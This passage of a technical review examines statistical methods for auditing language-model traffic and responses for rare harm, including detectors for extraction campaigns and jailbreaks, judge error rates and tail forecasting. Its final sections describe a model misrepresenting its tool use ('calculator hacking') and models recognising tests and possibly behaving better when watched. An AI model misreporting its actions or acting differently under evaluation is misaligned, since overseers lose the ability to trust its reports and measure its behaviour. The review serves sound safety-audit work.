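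Even without drift, eight weeks of history may be too few for a 1% threshold. Khilar drew many windows from each week, but windows from the same week resemble one another. If they were identical, a new week's statistic would exceed the highest of the previous eight with probability one in nine. A valid 1% threshold would then need at least 99 past weeks, or about two years, and traffic that old is a poor basis for judging this week's.

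The measured false-alarm rate of 7.5% is imprecise because it amounts to alarms in fewer than two of 24 weeks. Khilar calculates that even a test with no false alarms in 24 independent weeks could have a true rate of about 12%. Still, every test in the comparison except the group test exceeded its nominal rate, so HC was not unusual in doing so.

Other studies also show that WildChat's traffic changes a great deal. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided the English prompts into twelve consecutive periods and compared samples with MAUVE, a measure of overlap between two collections of text that approaches zero as they diverge. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different regions. These figures describe prompts rather than harm scores, so they do not measure how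 far the tail of F0 moves, but they do suggest that an auditor should not calibrate on one country's users and test another's.

Repetition is just as severe. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts a conversation as templated if it shares its first 500 characters with at least 100 others. It finds that 39% of the 4.8 million conversations in a later release of WildChat are templated, and that the ten most common templates account for over 15% of the release. In a batch of a million conversations with the same mix, each of those ten would supply about 15,000 on average. If harmless replies to one of them pass a cut-off 1% of the time, where the auditor expects 0.1%, that template alone adds 135 unexpected high scores, which is more than four standard deviations of the count expected for the whole batch.

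Templates became much more common after September 2024. Khilar's data end before then, so current traffic may be harder to calibrate on than the traffic in the study.

### A test on groups of accounts

The group test in the table first turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then summarises each account's messages and removes whatever was already common in the previous four weeks. Finally, it finds the strongest pattern that several accounts share and selects the accounts that contribute most to it as a candidate group.

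The group's score compares its concentration at two scales:

log(concentration by broad topic) − log(concentration of near-duplicates).

Both terms come from the same accounts in the same week, so changes that affect both largely cancel. Khilar attributes the test's low false-alarm rate to this cancellation. Comparing two models on the same prompts has a similar advantage.

The group test's lead came more from calibration than from sensitivity. When Khilar adjusted every threshold after the fact to give exactly 1% false alarms, the group test detected 80% of the maths campaigns, the test on all traffic 70% and the MMD test 58%. Over all possible thresholds, the test on all traffic did better than the group test, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.88.

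When the group test raises an alarm, it also flags a particular group of accounts. Between 94% and 100% of the flagged accounts were planted, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of all the planted accounts.

Khilar developed the tests on these 24 weeks, so the results on them are somewhat optimistic. A single run on 17 later weeks, with every setting fixed in advance, is better evidence. In that run, the group test detected 86% of maths campaigns with 1.8% false alarms. A revised version, which does not use how concentrated each account is and checks only for accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction, detected all of them with 1.9% false alarms.

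A weekly rate of 1.8% adds up to about a 25% chance of a false alarm within 16 weeks, and clean runs in the study produced alarms about that often. Khilar also tried a running test that combines evidence from successive weeks and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. It typically needed three weeks to detect an obvious campaign. In general, the best such test takes about

log(1/α) / D

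weeks, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between weekly scores with and without a campaign. An auditor who expects harm to persist could use the same approach to detect a rate too low to show in any single week. It requires weekly scores that are independent and correctly calibrated, since a small error in F0 would also accumulate.

The group test does not recognise copying as such. When groups of three or ten ordinary accounts ran a standard maths benchmark, it fired in 79% to 80% of weeks. Khilar proves a simple limit on any test in this position. Suppose a harmless group that looks exactly like a campaign appears in a fraction π of clean weeks. The test must fire on those weeks as often as it fires on real campaigns, so

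power ≤ α/π.

If such a group appears one week in ten, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has at most 10% power. The same limit applies to harm scores when a harmless change in traffic, such as a surge of crime fiction, produces the same scores as harmful outputs.

### When planted accounts are rare

Fifty copying accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05% of the population, far below the shares in these experiments. At shares of 0.4% to 2.5%, Khilar found no detector that was both calibrated and powerful.

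To find out why, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations while keeping 50 planted accounts. The group test's power fell from 100% when planted accounts made up 20% of the population to 80% at 5%, 42% at 2%, 15% at 1% and zero at 0.5%, even with thresholds taken from the clean test windows themselves, which no company could do in practice. When Khilar scored the planted accounts directly, they still exceeded the threshold every time. The test missed them because it selected groups of ordinary users that shared stronger patterns.

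Scoring up to twenty candidate groups instead of one largely solved this. With the same idealised thresholds, this method detected 93% to 100% of campaigns down to a share of 0.5%. But with thresholds that a company could set in practice, the best version had a false-alarm rate of 5%. Pooling different weeks had probably made the problem easier, because it removed coordination between users in the same week.

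Knowing some of the planted accounts helps far more than using a better statistic. Given 30% of the planted accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them by adding the accounts whose messages differed from normal traffic in the way most similar to the known ones. That calculation assumed that the number of planted accounts was known. An auditor who has confirmed a few harmful responses could likewise search for others that resemble them.

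### Tests on whole windows of traffic

The MMD test in Khilar's comparison comes from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), which reported a false-alarm rate of only 0.3%. The test takes a window of 1,500 queries, regardless of which accounts sent them, represents each query by its meaning, and measures how far the window is from batches of ordinary queries. Liu and colleagues tried it on fourteen pairings of ordinary queries with queries meant to copy a model.

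The test detected 59.0% of windows in which 5% of queries came from a copier, 93.7% at a 10% share and all of them at 25%. On five of the pairings, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% in windows of 100 queries to 74.4% in windows of 1,500. A 5% share of 1,500 queries is 75, about twice √n, so these results also concern signals that are common by the theory's standards.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate makes the test look more reliable than it is. The threshold was the 95th percentile of distances between pairs of ordinary batches, which should give about 5% false alarms. But Liu and colleagues averaged each test window's distance over 20 reference batches, and an average varies less than a single distance. With one reference batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%. More importantly, the ordinary test queries came from the same collections as the reference queries, so the experiment included no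 change over time. On dated weeks of WildChat, Khilar's version of the test had a false-alarm rate of 11.6% instead of the nominal 1%.

Liu and colleagues also mixed copying queries into the reference data. When copying queries made up 5% of both the reference and the window, the test flagged only 0.3% of windows, because the two no longer differed. With the same reference, it flagged 62.7% of clean windows, since MMD responds to a missing group of queries as readily as to an additional one. HC and BJ are one-sided, so they would not flag clean windows for this reason.

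*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the same idea to attacks mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary traffic. The test compares a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing prompts, rather than the text of the prompts. It looks for features that distinguish the new batch from an attack-free reference, and returns those features along with an anomaly score.

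The test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3 (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse). The features also separated direct requests from those wrapped in additional instructions, which could help a reviewer understand an alarm. However, this result does not establish a reliable false-alarm rate on traffic that changes over time.

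### From prompts to responses

All these tests examine users' prompts. If two models receive the same prompts, and one refuses every dangerous request while the other answers them all, the tests give the same result for both. They also miss harmful replies to ordinary questions. An auditor can use prompts to judge where harm is more likely and whether the mix of topics has moved away from the calibration set, but a person or a program still has to score the responses.

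For this reason, HC's failure to detect copying is weak evidence about its power in a harm audit. A harm classifier scores each response separately, and a harmful response usually gets a raised score. But HC would also miss harm that is visible only across many responses, such as a propaganda campaign made of unremarkable posts. The false alarms are more directly relevant, because harm scores drift as the prompts change.

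Harmful traffic also changes over time, which affects a test's power. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Missing one harmful item in twenty has little effect on a test of a whole batch if the misses are scattered, but a large effect if all the harm in the batch is of a new kind that the classifier scores as ordinary.

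Retraining the detector weekly on its own classifications reduced its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per query. But retraining changes the scores of harmless items, so an auditor would have to rescore the calibration set with each new version.

Piet and colleagues also built a detector that combines a suspected jailbreak with known harmful questions, sends them to a model and checks whether the replies are harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector, but it found some new attacks that the retrained detector did not. Piet and colleagues note that detectors based on responses often flag harmful replies to prompts that are not jailbreaks. Those flags are errors when counting jailbreaks, but an auditor of responses needs to find those replies too.

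## Studies of rare harmful outputs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run HC or BJ on the harm scores of model responses. Repeated searches of arXiv found only related work. Shihab and colleagues cite Donoho and Jin for the mathematics behind their contamination audits, and *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites Berk and Jones. Developers may have tried the tests privately, but there are no public figures for how often either test detects harmful responses.

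Researchers who study rare harm use methods other than higher criticism and Berk-Jones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to a batch audit. Researchers at OpenAI take real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. An AI grader checks each response for a particular kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags serves as a forecast of how often the model will misbehave that way after release. The analysis covers about 1.3 million conversations and, for the latest model, 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

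### A judge that answers yes or no

When a grader gives only two possible scores, HC and BJ have only one useful p-value threshold to test. If the grader flags 1% of harmless responses, every flagged response has a p-value of 0.01 and every other response has a p-value of 1. HC then becomes the standardised excess of flags over the expected number, and BJ becomes the likelihood ratio for the same count. Both rise with the count, so at a given false-alarm rate they flag the same batches as a binomial test.

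Suppose a batch of 100,000 responses contains 100 harmful ones, and the judge flags 1% of harmless responses and 90% of harmful ones. It would flag about 1,089 responses (999 harmless and 90 harmful), compared with an expected 1,000 in a batch with no harmful responses. The standard deviation of the count is about 31, so the excess is 2.8 standard deviations. An auditor who knows the judge's exact error rate and uses a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect about 69% of such batches.

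Few auditors know the 1% rate exactly. If it is estimated from 10,000 harmless responses, the uncertainty in the estimate reduces the excess to about 0.9 standard deviations, by the calculation given earlier for a shared calibration set, and power falls to about 7%.

Reading the flagged responses works far better. Assuming a careful reader can recognise harmful responses, a person who reads all 1,089 finds about 90 of them and doesn't need to know the judge's error rate. Reading 35 flagged responses, chosen at random, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful response. Without the judge, a person would have to read about 3,000 responses for the same chance.

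This advantage does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose h harmless responses pass some cut-off, and the harmful ones raise the count by z standard deviations. There must then be about z√h harmful responses above the cut-off, so on average the reader has to read only

1 + √h / z

responses to find one. For an excess of four standard deviations, that is about nine responses when h is 1,000 and about 250 when h is a million. The same holds at every cut-off that HC and BJ try. Wherever either test would raise an alarm for a genuine reason, a reader who started at the right cut-off would soon find a harmful response.

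### How well anyone knows the judge's error rate

Published checks of judges are usually too small to establish a false-positive rate of 1%. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared AI judges with one human annotator's labels on 534 items. Six of their eight datasets, with 416 items in total, concern undesired output such as harmful or illegal advice. About half of those items are acceptable. A judge that made no mistakes on 208 acceptable items could still have a false-positive rate of 1.4%, or 1,400 false flags in a batch of 100,000.

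Biskupski and Kleber measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items that a judge flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful. The judge in the example would score 0.94 on a balanced dataset like theirs, but 0.15 on the batch of 100,000, because most of its flags in that batch are false.

Properly validating a judge requires reading many transcripts, especially when violations are rare. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners that look for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. They calculate that about 100 confirmed violations are enough to estimate a scanner's sensitivity to within seven or eight percentage points, if the true sensitivity is about 85%. Finding 100 violations means screening about 1,000 transcripts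 if one in ten has a violation, and about 100,000 if one in 1,000 does.

To save effort, Mohl and colleagues aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark and weighted the results to represent the rest. Even so, they struggled to collect 100 violations. One scanner caught 14 of the 20 violations of one type in the transcripts they read, but the weighting reduced its estimated sensitivity to 25%, because each violation it missed represented many more in the unread transcripts.

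Across four types of flaw and two scanner models, estimated sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 3% to 16%. These scanners look for faulty benchmarks rather than harm, and Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize their performance. But a judge with a 3% false-positive rate would flag 3,000 harmless responses in a batch of 100,000. With almost any estimate of that rate, the expected number of false flags would be uncertain by well over 90, the number of harmful responses flagged.

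OpenAI's graders are evidently much more selective, at least for some kinds of misbehaviour. In the simulation of GPT-5.4, one grader flagged only 1.7 responses per 100,000. Its false-positive rate cannot have been much higher, since that total includes false positives. At this rate, about 17 of a million responses would be flagged, and a global test would add nothing because a person can read them all in an hour or two.

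In categories with more flags, drift like that seen in other logs of real use would affect a test. In the typical category, the rate Williams and colleagues measured varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt complicate the comparison.

### What a clean review proves

When a reader finds nothing, the result still limits how common harm can be. If a fraction p of responses is harmful, n independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, of about

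3/n.

After 100,000 harmless responses, the true rate of harmful ones could still be 0.003%. At that rate, a model that answers a million queries a day could produce 30 harmful responses a day. If one of n responses is harmful, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if two are harmful, it rises to about 6.3/n.

A judge that misses some harm weakens the bound, because its sensitivity in effect multiplies n. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts with a perfect judge and 119 with one that catches half of the violations. For a rate of 2.5% they give 99 and 199, but those are the figures for 3%, and the correct ones are 119 and 239.

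They also assume that someone checks each flagged response and removes every false positive, which makes the combination of a judge and a reader powerful. The table uses the judge from the example and assumes that each method finds no sign of harm in the batch of 100,000 responses.

| What the auditor does | Result | Harmful responses per 100,000 that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 1,000 responses chosen at random | None harmful | 300 |
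| Counts flags, knowing the false-positive rate exactly | 1,000 flags | 58 |
| Counts flags, with the rate estimated from 10,000 harmless responses | 1,000 flags | 190 |
| Reads all 1,000 flagged responses | None harmful | 3.3 |

Reading the flagged responses gives a bound about 17 times as tight as the best possible count, and about 90 times as tight as reading the same number of responses at random. This bound relies on the judge's 90% sensitivity. If the batch contains a new kind of harm that the judge never flags, the bound does not cover it, and only the random sample offers any protection.

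### When a global test is worth having

A global test is useful mainly when people can't tell by reading the responses whether a batch contains harmful ones. Review may be too expensive, the responses may be private, or a single response may prove nothing on its own.

A reader who starts with the flagged responses needs to check only a few, so saving effort is a weaker reason to use HC or BJ than it seems. It becomes a stronger reason when each check takes days. Mohl and colleagues note that an AI agent can use between 100 million and a billion tokens on one task, far more than a person can read. Checking whether a chemical procedure would work might require a laboratory. In such cases an auditor could use HC or BJ to decide whether a batch is worth checking.

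Privacy is a better reason, because a company might refuse to show customers' conversations to an outside auditor but agree to release harm scores, or only the value of a test statistic. Williams and colleagues report only aggregate rates and exclude business customers and temporary chats. But privacy also makes calibration harder, since someone must vouch that the reference responses are harmless. The company could generate responses to the same private prompts with an older model and release the paired differences in score, which would let the auditor detect a change without reading the conversations.

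Global tests make the most sense when individual cases are inconclusive. A security bug in code written by a model may be an innocent mistake, and a slightly one-sided answer about an election may reflect the question. Only an excess of such responses over a suitable reference would suggest sabotage or bias. Similarly, in the training-data audits by Niu and colleagues, a test could flag a whole collection when few of its documents could be identified.

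One confirmed case is enough to show that a model can give working instructions for a nerve agent, whatever the batch's p-value or the judge's error rate. An auditor who only needs to know whether this can happen should spend the whole budget on finding and checking suspicious responses. Finding out how often the model fails requires an estimate of the rate, which neither a single case nor a significant test result provides.

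### Failures that concentrate on a few prompts

The 3/n bound applies to responses drawn independently from real use. Many safety evaluations instead sample the same prompts repeatedly, and failures tend to come from a minority of those prompts.

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse. For each model, the table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful response when the model answered once, always choosing its most likely next token, and the percentage that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples.

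| Model | One response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The smallest model eventually produced a harmful output for nearly every request. Olmo-3-7B did so for fewer than one request in five, and the 3/n bound puts its failure rate on each of the remaining requests below 0.03%.

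The chance of a harmful answer depends on a request's wording as well as its subject. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most effective rewording, so an auditor who tested only the original would have judged the subject safe.

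In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 90 prompts 100 times each, giving 9,000 responses per model. Repeated sampling uncovered failures on prompts that had looked safe after three responses, even though the temperature was zero, a setting at which many people expect identical answers. Failure rates varied widely across 18 risk categories, and none of the four models did well in all of them.

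The failure rate depended as much on the definition of failure as on the sampling. When Broadwater counted only harmful responses, Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. When cases where a model should have refused but did not were also counted, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma 3N's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS-20B's to 7.8%. A judge that scores gibberish as suspicious could therefore cause HC or BJ to flag a batch whose main fault is incoherence.

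A batch with no failures is weaker evidence of safety when failures are concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 prompts 100 times each and finds no failures. If a bad prompt fails every time, the 100,000 responses provide no more evidence than 1,000 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% instead of 0.003%. If one prompt in 1,000 is bad, there is a 37% chance that the batch contains no bad prompts, in which case no statistical test can detect the harm. Sampling many different prompts once each is usually a better way to learn whether harm exists.

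Repeated sampling makes HC and BJ useful even when the judge answers only yes or no, because the auditor can count the flags for each prompt and turn each count into a p-value. Suppose the auditor uses the judge from the example, and 50 of the 1,000 prompts draw a harmful response 3% of the time. The total number of flags is then 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. About 43 prompts have at least four flags, compared with 18 expected by chance, an excess of 5.7 standard deviations. HC and BJ would find a useful cut-off without the auditor having to specify four in advance.

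If the same 150 harmful responses came from only ten prompts, each of those prompts would have about 14 flags, while a harmless prompt would almost never have as many as six. The auditor could see the problem without a formal test. But false positives also cluster on particular prompts, so the p-values are valid only if the auditor knows the judge's error rate for each prompt.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

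Ordinary sampling requires many responses when failures are rare. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimating a rate a hundred times lower with the same relative precision would take a million responses to each prompt.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by importance sampling. They draw k responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the change:

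estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) · P(x)/Q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge calls response x harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model writes x, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version writes it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a failure.

The researchers make the unsafe version by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, a technique called activation steering. Too little steering produces few harmful responses, while too much produces responses that the original model would hardly ever write, so the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted responses. The researchers therefore tune the steering strength, blend the two models' predictions, and sometimes have the unsafe version write only the opening of a response.

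The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor of a commercial model usually can't use it. It also estimates how often the judge would call a response harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect the estimate. The judge probably makes few false positives here, since most harmless answers to StrongREJECT's requests are plain refusals. Ordinary traffic would be harder to judge because it includes harmless responses about crime fiction and chemistry homework.

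Another approach also starts with a less safe version of the model but extrapolates instead of reweighting. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a numerical score called a logit. The auditor can mix the logits of the less safe version and the original in different proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. If compliance falls from 30% to 3% to 0.3% as the original's share rises in equal steps, and the original is two steps further on, the forecast is 0.003%. The forecast is wrong if compliance doesn't keep falling at the same rate. It can also miss a kind of failure that is typical of the original model but rare in the less safe version.

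RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), requires neither the model's weights nor an unsafe version of the model. Like HC and BJ, it uses a graded score. It finds the score that, for example, the most extreme tenth of responses exceed, then explores prompts similar to those that produced them to find the score that a tenth of the new responses exceed, and so on. The probability of the final event is the product of these shares, so three steps of one tenth followed by a last share of 40% give 0.04%.

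RareTrap estimated the probability of very long responses with as few as 200 evaluations, and it triggered them in all 12 models tested. Eshra and colleagues did not test it on harmful responses. The probabilities refer to artificial prompts that the method builds from another model's vocabulary, so they can be used to compare models but don't show how often real users would see a failure.

Forecasting goes a step further and asks what will happen on prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour of interest. They convert it to a score

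ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such high scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the worst 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001 and the worst 0.1% of at least 0.001. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The straight line implies that it falls by another quarter each time the set of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore elicit the harmful output about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

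Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

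Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very effective, because many small probabilities add up. Risk is therefore often, but not always, concentrated in a few prompts, and an auditor who checks only the worst ones may miss much of it.

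*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses toxicity scores to show that extrapolating a tail from a small sample is risky. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input appeared to change the shape of the tail considerably, and the fitted curve passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the apparent effect was 30 times smaller.

Zhou also found that the scores seemed to have a heavy tail only because the classifier's outputs cannot exceed 1. On a scale without that limit, the tail was light. Zhou's study compares tail shapes and does not contradict the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who checked them against larger sets of prompts. But it is a good reason to distrust a fitted curve when there is no larger set to check it against.

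All these methods target behaviour that the auditor can already describe. HC and BJ can in principle respond to unfamiliar kinds of harm if the classifier gives the harmful outputs unusual scores.

### Behaviour that is missing from the batch

No method can detect behaviour that does not occur in the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure happening once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%.

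A batch can also misrepresent less rare behaviour. The largest error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A more sensitive test on the simulated responses could not have found cases that the simulation failed to produce.

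The gap could be deliberate if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The share of simulated deployments it labelled as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

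Suppose a model gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, a batch of 100,000 test responses contains about one harmful response, instead of the 100 expected in real use. If it recognises 14%, the highest share consistent with the simulated figures, the batch contains about 86. This is an extreme case, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not act on that ability. But before applying HC, BJ or any other method to a test batch, an auditor should make the prompts hard to distinguish from real ones.
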